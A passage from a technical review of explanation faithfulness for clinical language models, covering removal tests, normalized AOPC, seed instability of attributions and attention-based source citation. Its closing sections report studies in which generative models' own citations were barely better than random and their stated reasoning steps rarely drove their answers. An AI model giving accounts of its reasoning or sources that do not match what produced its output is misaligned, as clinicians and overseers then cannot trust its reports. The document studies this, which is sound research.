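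Faithful explanations should sometimes have low plausibility. If a model misses a code because it overlooked the evidence, a faithful explanation shouldn't highlight that evidence. AttInGrad's plausibility was 43.9 for codes the model assigned correctly and 35.7 for codes it missed, while attention's was 39.6 and 27.7. Edin and colleagues recommend improving faithfulness first and then trying to bring the model's reasoning closer to a human's, because optimizing plausibility directly may reward explanations that don't reflect how the model reasons.

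### Training the model to use fewer words

Edin and colleagues also tried to make the model itself rely less on irrelevant tokens. They borrowed three techniques from research on adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to give the same output despite small, deliberately harmful changes to its input:

- **Input gradient regularization** adds a penalty to the training loss when small changes to the token vectors would change the loss a lot.
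- **Projected gradient descent** searches for the tiny changes to the token vectors that do the most damage, then trains the model to predict correctly despite them.
- **Token masking** finds a mask that hides about 90% of the input without changing the predictions much, then trains the model to give similar outputs with and without the mask.

For comparison, they trained another model with supervised attention, which rewards attention weights that match the evidence marked by annotators. These are the plausibility scores:

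| Training | Attention | Gradient × input | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Input gradient regularization | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |
| Supervised attention | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Robust training hardly changed coding accuracy and had a small effect on the explanations. Two of the techniques raised the score for gradient × input by about 1.5 points, while projected gradient descent didn't help. Edin and colleagues say they couldn't establish whether the robust models really used fewer irrelevant words.

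Supervised attention raised the plausibility of attention explanations by 5.6 points but raised the plausibility of gradient × input explanations by only 0.4. If the model had learned to use better evidence, we would expect the gradient explanations to improve as well. Edin and colleagues suggest that the supervision mainly corrected the attention weights and changed the model's underlying logic little.

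Their main result is that AttInGrad with token masking (41.9) was about as plausible as supervised attention (42.2), without needing evidence annotations for training. This is useful because each version of ICD would need its own annotations.

They also claim better faithfulness, with a sufficiency of 0.18 against 0.42 for supervised attention. That claim is weaker because it compares two different models. When attention was the explanation for both, sufficiency was 0.24 for the token-masking model and 0.42 for the supervised one, so most of the difference came from changing the model rather than from using AttInGrad. In the same paper, they criticize two earlier studies for comparing perturbation scores between models.

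### Why scores from different models aren't comparable

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) object to such comparisons in *Normalized AOPC*. They imagine two models that each add up four features. The first weights the features 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second weights them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when all the features are present, and each model's weights are a perfect explanation of its output.

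Removing the features in order of weight lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. The second explanation gets a better score only because its model relies on fewer features.

Real models differ even more. On restaurant and business reviews of up to 12 words, the researchers tried every order of removal to find the best score any explanation could get. It was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that had compared raw scores between models.

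Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the toy note, the highest possible AOPC is 0.190 and the lowest is −0.061. The order that starts with "sepsis" and "intubated" reaches the highest, so its normalized score is 1. Attention scores at or near the bottom of the scale, with 0.10 if we remove "sepsis" second and 0 if we remove "intubated" second.

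Across five datasets of reviews, news and sentence pairs, normalization often changed which models appeared most faithful. For comprehensiveness, Kendall's tau between the raw and normalized rankings was 0.25 to 0.93 for models and 0.81 to 0.99 for explanation methods. The table of methods for medical coding is therefore probably fairly reliable, because all of its rows describe the same kind of model. The comparison between token masking and supervised attention isn't reliable. Dividing by the original probability doesn't solve this, because it corrects for differences in confidence but not for how many words each model uses.

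Normalization is slow for long notes. Trying every removal order is impossible for more than a few words, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. The number of model runs grows with the square of the length, so a note of 2,000 tokens would need about 15 times as many.

### Two mentions of one diagnosis

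Repeated evidence makes removal tests misleading, just as it does single-token deletion. Suppose a summary mentions hypertension twice, each mention gets half of the attention, and the vector for each mention alone gives a logit of 4. Their attention-weighted sum is also 4, which gives a probability of 0.98 for the hypertension code. If we delete one mention, the softmax moves all the attention to the other, and the logit is still 4. Each mention therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero. If we delete both, and every other token gives a logit of −2, the probability falls to 0.12.

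A test that removes tokens one after another will detect this if the explanation ranks both mentions near the top. Removing the first mention still has no effect, so even a perfect explanation gets a lower average than it would for a note with one mention. *Normalized AOPC* includes a similar model, which needs only one feature from each of two pairs. No explanation of that model can score above 0.6 on comprehensiveness.

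No pair of scores can show both the effect of removing each mention alone and the combined effect of the two mentions. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both scores would have to be zero, but their sum would also have to equal the combined effect.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found the same effect inside larger generative models and named it attention self-repair. They compare it to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier alone wouldn't save the prisoner, so both would appear innocent if they were stopped one at a time.

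Gradients have the same blind spot. If *s*ⱼ is a token's attention score before the softmax, *α*ⱼ is its weight afterwards, and *g*ⱼ is how fast the logit changes with that weight, then:

∂*z*/∂*s*ⱼ = *α*ⱼ Σₖ *α*ₖ (*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

In the hypertension example, *g* is each token's logit. It is 4 for both mentions, and the other tokens have almost no weight, so the sum is close to zero. Raising one mention's attention score takes weight from the other, and the two changes cancel out.

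Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), recalculates the softmax during the backward pass as if the attention were spread more evenly. Tokens with different logits then contribute to the sum, so the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also treats the scaling in layer normalization as constant. Wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, GIM halves the gradients, because ordinary gradients would count that input twice.

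Edin and colleagues tested GIM on six datasets, including fact-checking and film reviews, using seven generative models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They report that it was more faithful than existing gradient methods. None of the datasets contained clinical notes, which would be a good test of GIM because discharge summaries often repeat a diagnosis. They chose the softmax adjustment partly because it produced faithful explanations, so good scores on removal tests are less surprising than they would be for a method derived entirely from theory.

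### Notes full of masks

One objection to deletion, LIME and SHAP is that they run the model on unnatural text. This applies equally to the removal tests used to evaluate them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that the altered texts should resemble the model's training data.

Masking random tokens partly checks whether the masks themselves lower the probability. In the medical coding experiment, it lowered the probability by only 3%, so the presence of masks can't explain falls of 75% to 86%. Sufficiency is harder to interpret because the test leaves at most 100 tokens visible in a note that may have 2,000. Keeping only the tokens selected with gradient × input lowered the probability by just 17%, so the model can clearly assign many codes from a short list of words. But it may respond differently to "endocarditis"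 among hundreds of masks than to "endocarditis" in a full account of a hospital stay.

How unusual the altered text is depends heavily on the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) counted altered news texts as out of distribution if they were less probable than 99% of the original sentences. When mask symbols replaced the highlighted words, 86% to 98% of texts were out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, but less than 2% were for a fine-tuned one. For the instruction-tuned model, the share was 12% to 60% when the words were deleted and 5% to 6% when another language model wrote replacements. A removal test on a general-purpose chatbot could therefore mostly measure how it responds to out-of-distribution text.

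*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that, with generative models, an attribution method's score can improve simply because the altered text retains more information. It proposes controlling for the amount retained when comparing methods.

One response to strange inputs is to retrain the model on the altered texts, but this shows whether the removed words were useful for the task, not whether the original model used them. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) instead proposes masking words during fine-tuning, so that the model has already been trained on masked text before the test begins.

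### Agreement and validity

In their August 2026 paper on inherently interpretable language models, Madsen and colleagues turn these concerns into two conditions for a faithful explanation.

The first is **agreement**: the scores must predict the effect of changing the input before anyone runs the changed input through the model. If Δ*z* is the observed change in the logit and Δ*ẑ* is the change that the scores imply, the condition is

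|Δ*z* − Δ*ẑ*| ≤ *ξ*

where *ξ* is the largest error we are willing to accept.

This is stricter than comprehensiveness, which depends only on the order of the tokens. Multiplying every score by ten would leave comprehensiveness unchanged but make the predicted changes in the logit badly wrong. In the toy note, gradient × input gives the separator a score of −0.66, so removing it should raise the logit by 0.66, but the logit actually rises by 1.5.

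Agreement also depends on which changes we try. In the hypertension example, single-token deletion gives both mentions a score of zero. These scores are exactly right for removing either mention alone, but they imply that removing both would also have no effect, when doing so lowers the logit from 4 to −2. Madsen and colleagues therefore define faithfulness for a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, both of which are missing when a paper simply calls an explanation "faithful".

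The second condition is **validity**, which requires that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the test uses. Ordinary clinical classifiers don't meet it, because their developers fine-tune them on complete notes. Edin and colleagues' token-masking model comes closer, since it learned to assign codes with about 90% of the input hidden. That training resembles the sufficiency test, which keeps only the important words, more than the comprehensiveness test, which hides them.

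Madsen and colleagues include masking in the main training of their model, Steerling-8B, which learns to restore randomly hidden words. They argue that the mask then has a definite meaning for the model, namely that there is no information at this position. They limit their claim to particular kinds of explanation and don't say that people can understand everything the model does.

Even with this kind of training, some removal tests will produce unusual inputs. A good comprehensiveness test hides every mention of a diagnosis and leaves the rest of a long note intact, which random masking will rarely do. A hospital also can't make removal tests valid for a finished model without training it further. That would produce a new model, and a removal test on it wouldn't show whether the old model's explanations were faithful.

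## Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a model with a new random seed can change its explanation of a note even if the predicted risk stays the same. Good evidence supports this, although most of it comes from text other than clinical notes. What the instability means is less clear, because two models can both have faithful explanations that share no words.

### Equally good models

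When developers fine-tune an encoder, the random seed usually controls the starting weights of the output layers, the order of the training notes, and which units the network switches off at each step to prevent overfitting. The encoder starts from the same pretrained weights every time. Studies that change only the fine-tuning seed therefore vary only part of the randomness, and pretraining a new encoder would probably make a bigger difference.

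A bad model might well have different explanations from a good one, so a fair comparison has to control for accuracy. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) set two conditions in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. The models must be equivalent, meaning their accuracies on the test set don't differ significantly, and the text must be concordant, meaning all the models predict the same class for it. If both conditions hold, the predictions give us no reason to prefer one model's explanation over another's. The first condition is easier to meet with a small test set, so quite different models could count as equivalent on a mortality dataset with few deaths.

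Researchers call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. It occurs across different kinds of model as well as across seeds. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compared several kinds trained on the same data. Every pair agreed on more than 70% of test predictions, but the models' rankings of the important features were inconsistent.

A reader of a single paper usually can't see this variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing, 24 of which used one fixed seed.

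### Measuring how much explanations differ

The simplest measure compares the most important words in two explanations. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of top-ranked words, their Jaccard similarity is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two top-ten lists that share five words have a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. Jaccard values are lower than most readers would expect, since a similarity of 0.5 means the lists share two thirds of their words. If each list holds a random 25% of the tokens, the similarity is about 0.14.

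Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau are less suitable for long notes because the result depends mostly on unimportant words. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves and gives more weight to the few words with extreme scores.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, correlate each model's explanation with the average explanation from the other models, then take the mean of these correlations. The result is higher than the correlation between two individual models because averaging removes much of the noise from one of the two explanations being compared. If every pair of models has the same correlation *ρ* and there are many models, the correlation with the average explanation is about √*ρ*. A value of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between two individual models.

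These measures usually compare positions in the text, not meanings. If a discharge summary mentions hypertension twice and two models highlight different mentions, the overlap is zero, although a coder would consider the explanations identical. Comparing linked concepts instead of tokens would avoid this but would add the linker's errors.

### Clinical notes and clinical time series

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained convolutional and recurrent networks with attention, using ten seeds for each. They used reviews, news and tweets, as well as the diabetes and anemia tasks that Jain and Wallace had built from MIMIC-III. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds.

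They measured differences on the top 20% of positions by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard similarity. If the 40% to 60% figure is a Jaccard distance, two lists still shared 57% to 75% of their words, compared with 20% for random lists, so the explanations were unstable but far from arbitrary.

Madhyastha and Jain compared gradient scores with attention weights on two datasets, one of them about diabetes, and the two varied in much the same way. LIME, which they tested on film reviews and news, was also unstable. These results make it harder to attribute the instability to attention alone. An attention step can produce the same output from many different sets of weights, so models trained with different seeds could learn different weights and still use the words in the same way. But that wouldn't explain why gradients and LIME varied too.

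Madhyastha and Jain report that attention was especially unstable on the diabetes notes. Note length is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the anemia notes are longer (2,188 tokens on average, against 1,858). Some of the instability may come from differences in quality between the trained models, since the convolutional network's accuracy on diabetes had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across seeds.

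The largest clinical experiment used time series, which record many measurements over time, rather than text. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM, each from random starting weights, to predict death and classify how ill patients were. Each attention weight applied to one measurement at one time. For individual patients, the attention weights differed significantly across the versions and were not consistently higher for the same measurements and times.

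Time series may be especially prone to this problem. A patient's blood pressure at three o'clock contains much the same information as the reading at four o'clock, so a network loses little by attending to one instead of the other. Notes also repeat information, but not necessarily to the same degree.

### Two hundred copies of one classifier

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model, 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The 100 most accurate models scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a difference that was not significant on 1,000 test articles. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which always gives the same scores for a given model and text, so any variation in a text's scores had to come from the models.

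They reported correlations for two short news texts. Across all 200 models, the average correlation between explanations was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Restricting the comparison to the 100 most accurate models hardly changed the averages (0.15 and 0.42). Two texts are too few to estimate how unstable explanations usually are, but they show that the instability depends on the text.

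For one article, the models from two of the seeds highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the model from a third seed highlighted "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three classified the article correctly. Most readers would find the third explanation the most sensible, and a developer who tried a few seeds could publish it without doing anything dishonest. This is another way researchers can select a plausible explanation, and readers can't detect it in a paper that shows one heatmap from one seed.

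Loncour and colleagues then investigated what makes explanations more or less stable. They fine-tuned 200 models for each task and selected 100 equivalent ones. In the easiest task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the model had to identify which. All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, and the correlation between their explanations and the mean explanation was close to 1. Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered this correlation slightly.

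Another version replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy was still perfect, but the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7. LRP can only score words that are present, and no word in these sentences was the reason for the prediction.

The same difficulty could explain why Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention varied so much between seeds on notes from patients without diabetes. A developer could reasonably show such a note without highlights.

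The 0.7 is also surprisingly high, given that random explanations would score about 0. Loncour and colleagues noticed that the highest average scores seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. If so, part of the agreement between models came from positions that had nothing to do with the class. Stability alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is informative, because a method that always highlighted the first line of a note would be perfectly stable.

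The type of task had a larger effect than the class or the word order. Explanations for news and opinion articles differed in stability from explanations for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics, which the models classified with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the datasets also differed in language and length. By the same reasoning, explanations should be more stable for coding a disease that notes usually name than for predicting death, where many weak signs overlap. Results from French newspaper articles can't show how large that difference would be.

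### Comparison with an untrained model

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, asked whether two trained models agree with each other more than a trained model agrees with an untrained one. They tested four encoders of the BERT family on financial headlines, two sets of film reviews, and biographies. For each encoder, they trained two models starting from different random output layers. They made the "untrained" model by replacing a trained model's output layers with random ones.

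The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens, out of 100, over all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.)

For the three gradient methods, training the output layers made almost no difference to the overlap. A similarity of 68 between two trained models therefore does not show that both have learned the same thing about the task, because the gradient method gives as much overlap when one model's output layers are untrained. SHAP did much better on this comparison, and its explanations evidently depend on what the output layers have learned.

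However, the "untrained" model kept the trained model's encoder, which could account for much of the overlap. The test would be more informative if it also included a fully random network. The researchers also scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which can't show whether the token counted for or against a class.

Zafar and colleagues also found that every method needed to remove fewer tokens than a random ranking to change an untrained model's prediction. This seems to be what a faithful method should do, because a model with random output layers still depends on some words more than others, but they count it as a failure. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend that researchers who report a removal score also report the score for an untrained model. This comparison also helps address the coincidence objection, though if the untrained model keeps the encoder,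 it tests only what the output layers learned.

### Sentences instead of words

One proposed remedy is to score whole sentences instead of words. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested this on film reviews, Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts. On the abstracts, the model had to classify the patient's condition into one of five groups, and with SHAP the median gain in similarity between two trained models' explanations was 9 to 17 points. On Wikipedia articles, sentence scores were less stable than word scores, by 4 to 25 points.

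Part of the medical gain may come from selecting so few sentences. The top 25% of an eight-sentence abstract is only two sentences, so two models have a fair chance of choosing the same two. Highlighting whole sentences can also hide disagreement. If one model uses "sepsis" and another uses "norepinephrine" in the same sentence, both will highlight that sentence. That is enough for a coder who only wants to find the evidence, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know which word each model used.

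### A depression classifier with stable explanations

Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026) report much more consistent explanations in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*. They trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, another encoder of the BERT type, to detect signs of depression in Reddit posts, and repeated the training with ten seeds. SHAP scores for the 20 most important tokens had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs.

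The most likely explanation for the difference is pooling. Karthiga and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the top tokens of single posts or of the whole test set. Elsewhere in the paper they add up SHAP values across the test set to find words such as "hopeless", "nothing" and "pain". Adding up scores cancels noise. Suppose that each word's score has a stable part and a random part that differs between posts and seeds, and that the correlation between two seeds is only 0.2 for a single post. After averaging over 60 posts, the correlation would be

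0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/60) ≈ 0.94

A list for the whole dataset can therefore be stable even when explanations for individual patients are very unstable, and a doctor usually needs the individual explanation.

The task may also be easier to explain. The labels depended on which Reddit community a post came from and on explicit suicidal language, so a few words probably identify the class in many posts. The training set was large (162,452 posts), and the F1 score varied only from 0.912 to 0.916 across seeds. Restricting the correlation to 20 tokens that the models rank highly could also raise it.

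The result needs replication in any case, because some of the paper's other numbers can't be right. It reports an accuracy of 0.856 for an LSTM baseline on a test set with equally sized classes, but the reported precision of 0.514 and recall of 0.748 would imply an accuracy of about 0.52.

### Does instability show that explanations are unfaithful?

Yadav and Subbian take the inconsistent attention weights as a challenge to the assumption that attention is faithful, but this inference needs further evidence.

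Suppose that "sepsis" and "vasopressor" (a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure) always occur together in the training notes. Model A starts from a logit of −3 and adds 5 if the note contains "sepsis". Model B does the same for "vasopressor". The models give a probability of 0.88 to notes with both words and 0.05 to notes with neither, so no test on similar notes can distinguish them. Yet faithful explanations of the two models differ, giving "sepsis" a score of 5 and "vasopressor" 0 for Model A, and the reverse for Model B.

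*Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) also notes of its own results that if two groups of features are perfectly correlated, an explanation may pick either at random. The paper therefore compared the best two groups as well, and found that over 60% of runs agreed on average.

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical explanations for equivalent models, meaning models that give the same output for every possible input. Models A and B don't meet that condition. For a note about a patient who needs a vasopressor after heart surgery but doesn't have sepsis, Model A gives a risk of 0.05 while Model B gives 0.88. Zafar and colleagues present their comparison of two trained models as a test of this requirement, but agreement on a test set is a much weaker condition than agreement on every input. As Bogaert and colleagues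 note, some researchers reject the requirement even for models that are strictly equivalent.

The difference between the two explanations is therefore useful, because it identifies the kind of patient for whom the models would disagree. Real models with nearly equal accuracy do behave differently. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) fine-tuned a large model to detect toxic text and found that balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while a measure of unequal treatment of religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. If explanations of those models had all been the same, they would probably have been incomplete.

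This also helps reconcile Yadav and Subbian with *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), which concludes that attention, used properly, is an efficient and effective tool for explaining such models. Attention could be a fairly good guide to each trained model while the models differ from one another. Researchers have to test whether it is on each model separately.

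### Separating noise from real differences

Some of the variation between explanations comes from the random sampling in methods such as LIME and SHAP. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) measures this by running LIME repeatedly on one model and counting how many variables each pair of runs shares. It calls this agreement "stability", but *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) calls it "consistency" and uses "instability" for changes caused by adding noise to the input.

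The noise can be very large. *More Than Words* ran SHAP ten times on the same model and the same text. With BERT, the overlap between runs was typically 65 points higher for sentences than for words on the medical abstracts. The maximum is 100, so the overlap for words was at most 35 on at least half of the abstracts. The comparison favored sentences, though this doesn't make the word scores any more reliable. A text with 11 sentences has only 2,048 subsets of sentences, and the software was set to draw 2,070 samples, enough to try them all.

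By the same reasoning, the limit for words on film reviews is 38, yet Zafar, Donini and colleagues had found an average overlap of 68 between two different BERT models on film reviews from the same source. Explanations of two different models shouldn't overlap more than repeated explanations of one model. The earlier comparison may have reused the same random samples for both models, or drawn more of them. Similarity between seeds is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the similarity between repeated explanations of one model.

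A developer could separate noise from real differences in three steps:

1. Explain one trained model several times and increase the number of samples until the scores stop changing. Methods without random sampling, such as LRP, can skip this step.
2. Train several models with different seeds, keep those with equivalent accuracy, and compare their explanations on notes where their predictions agree.
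3. Exchange the highlights. Remove Model A's top words from the note and run both models on it, then do the same with Model B's top words.

For the sepsis example, the exchange lowers the probabilities by these amounts:

| | Remove "sepsis" | Remove "vasopressor" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.83 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.83 |

Each model responds to its own highlights and not to the other's, so the models themselves differ and both explanations are correct. If Model B had responded to "sepsis" and not to "vasopressor", its explanation would have been wrong. If both models had responded strongly to both words, each explanation would have been incomplete.

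The exchange has the usual weaknesses of removal tests, so writing a few realistic notes that contain only one of the two words would be a good further check. Loncour and colleagues leave the connection between stability and faithfulness as an open question, and an exchange like this on clinical notes would help answer it.

### Updating a hospital's model

Hospitals retrain models as their patients, staff and record systems change. After an update, a patient whose estimated risk is still 0.88 may have "vasopressor" highlighted instead of "sepsis". The highlighted word can change even if the patient's condition has not and the new data taught the model nothing about vasopressors, though a doctor could easily take the change as a sign of either.

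A hospital can check whether retraining on new data changed a model's explanations by comparing the old and new versions' explanations on a fixed set of old notes. It also needs a baseline, which it can get by retraining the old version on the old data with a few new random seeds. If the update changes the explanations no more than a new seed does, the hospital has no reason to attribute the change to the new data.

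Retraining can also invalidate a safety check. If an audit finds that a mortality prediction model ignores template separators, the finding applies only to the weights that were audited, and the next training run may produce a model that uses the separators. The hospital would need to repeat the audit after every update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

Changing the training can reduce this variation. Madhyastha and Jain kept a running average of the network's weights after every batch, and replaced the weights with it at the end of each pass through the data. On the diabetes task, this reduced the standard deviation of the convolutional network's accuracy from 2.26 points to 0.25, and attention and gradient scores also became more consistent. The convolutional network's mean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.9%, but the recurrent network's did not fall. The method produces one ordinary model,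 so the explanation still describes the model in use. But it doesn't make the models' choice of words any better medically, because if every run now chooses "sepsis", that agreement comes from the training procedure.

A simpler model can be stable for a similar reason. Bogaert and colleagues' logistic regression on 19 features of writing style produced the same explanation every time, with an accuracy of 88.9%. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would divide the credit equally between two words that always occur together, because an equal split makes the penalty smallest. On the five clinical tasks where Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace found logistic regression about as accurate as a recurrent network, using it would have given stable explanations with almost no loss of accuracy.

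The other option is to average the explanations of many models. This removes much of the noise and shows which words matter to most models that fit the data, which a researcher studying a disease would want to know. In the sepsis example, averaging the two explanations gives each word 2.5. That is wrong about both models, so a hospital that runs only one of them shouldn't show it to doctors as the reason for a prediction.

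Averaging the explanations of several models is correct if the hospital runs all the models and averages their logits. Gradient × input, deletion scores and Shapley values for the combined model are then exactly the averages of the separate models' scores. This isn't true of attention weights, because the combined model has no single set of them. The main drawback is computing time, which grows with the number of models. The explanations also get longer. When Bogaert and colleagues pooled 100 models, every word in the text had some relevance in at least one of them.

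Averaging scores across models can also hide a fault in one of them. If one model in ten gives a separator a score of 2 and the other nine give it 0, the average is 0.2, and the separator will probably not appear on the list. A developer should report the spread as well as the average, for example by stating that a word was among the top five in eight of ten models, and should examine any model whose scores differ markedly from the others before deploying it.

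## Reasons and sources given by generative clinical models

A coding model computes one logit for each code, so it is clear which output an attribution score explains. A model that writes a summary computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position, so anyone explaining the summary has to choose among these logits. An explanation of the token "failure" in "heart failure" may show little more than that it tends to follow "heart". Each new token also has its own attention weights over the source text and the words the model has already written, so no single heatmap covers the whole summary. Unlike a classifier, however, a generative model can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary language.

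Hospitals can therefore get two new kinds of explanation. Links from each generated sentence to a passage in the record can be quite accurate, but the reasons a model writes for its answer are often a poor guide to what changed that answer.

### Tracing a summary to its source

ClinTrace, a system that Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *From Attribution to Abstention*, turns attention weights into citations. It works in three steps:

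1. Split the source document into sentences.
2. For each token the model writes, average the attention weights over all layers and heads, and add up the averages within each source sentence. Assign the token to the source sentence with the largest total.
3. For each generated sentence, cite every source sentence that has at least a set share of its tokens.

Suppose a generated sentence has ten tokens, of which six are assigned to source sentence A, three to B and one to C. With a threshold of 25%, the sentence cites A and B. The second step tends to favour long source sentences because it sums the weights within each sentence rather than averaging them.

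Yan and colleagues tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 (general-purpose) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (fine-tuned on medical data). The models wrote the conclusions of 1,603 radiology reports from the findings, and summarized 1,405 text-only consultations between patients and doctors. Another 257 consultations included an image. The table compares ClinTrace's citations with those the models gave when asked to cite their sources. "Exact" is the percentage of generated sentences with exactly the right set of citations.

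| Model and method | Radiology, F1 | Radiology, exact | Consultations, F1 | Consultations, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ClinTrace | 92.2 | 75.6 | 88.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3, own citations | 28.5 | 2.7 | 34.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, random citations | 27.3 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 0.4 |
| HuatuoGPT, ClinTrace | 97.2 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 58.2 |
| HuatuoGPT, own citations | 32.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 | 0.9 |
| HuatuoGPT, random citations | 28.0 | 2.3 | 30.3 | 0.6 |

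The models' own citations were hardly better than random ones, while the attention weights usually identified the sentences that another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, had labelled as correct. Yan and colleagues checked these labels by hand for 100 sentences. ClinTrace also outperformed two methods that cite the most similar source sentence, but neither used a model designed to compare sentences. Such a model, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper, would have been a stronger baseline.

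### Flagging unsupported sentences

The same attention weights give each generated sentence a groundedness score. A token's score is the total attention on its assigned source sentence, and the sentence's score is the mean or maximum of its tokens' scores. A low score means attention was spread thinly over the document, which could be a sign that the model made something up. Claude labelled about 38% of each model's sentences as unsupported or only partly supported by the source.

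For HuatuoGPT, groundedness separated supported from unsupported sentences with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, about the same as the sentence-comparison model. For Qwen3, it reached only 0.59, while the sentence-comparison model reached 0.70. Even 0.59 is a favorable figure, because Yan and colleagues report the best way of combining token scores for each model. With the mean, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, Qwen3 scored 0.52, close to chance. They credit HuatuoGPT's medical training for the difference, but HuatuoGPT also comes from an earlier generation of Qwen models that can read images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

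They suggest withholding the least grounded sentences until a clinician has reviewed them. Withholding 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the fully supported share from 61.7% of all sentences to 72.6% of those that remained. HuatuoGPT wrote 3,000 sentences, and about 1,150 weren't fully supported. The 600 withheld would include about 490 of these, and the other 660 or so would stay in the summaries without a warning.

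### Sources, support and reasons

Suppose a sentence in a model's summary states that the patient has heart failure and cites the line "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure). A reader could take the citation to mean that the sentence restates that line, that the line is good evidence for the sentence, or that the model wrote the sentence because of that line. These are separate claims, and a method can be right about one and wrong about another.

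A correct source doesn't guarantee support, because the model may have found the right line and misreported it. Of HuatuoGPT's sentences with correct citations, 37% were not fully supported, compared with 58% of those with incorrect citations. (The paper's figures for Qwen3 don't fit together. It gives a supported share of 58% for sentences with correct citations and 42% for the others, but 62.2% overall, which can't be higher than both.)

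A correct source also doesn't show that the model depended on it. If the note also lists a low ejection fraction and a diuretic, the model might write the same sentence after someone deletes "history of CHF". Yan and colleagues compared the citations with Claude's labels rather than deleting the cited lines and rerunning the model, and they describe attention-based attribution as "correlational, not causal". Citations also can't explain why a summary left something out.

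A doctor checking a summary, like a coder checking a highlight, can verify the first two claims by reading the cited line. But if the model recommends a diagnosis or treatment, a link to a relevant passage doesn't show what the recommendation depended on.

### Removing the evidence a model quotes

Researchers usually test stated reasons with a version of the removal test. They ask a model for an answer and its reasons, remove one of those reasons from the question, and ask again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that grading whether the reasons are correct and complete can't replace such a test.

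*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction mark and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer.

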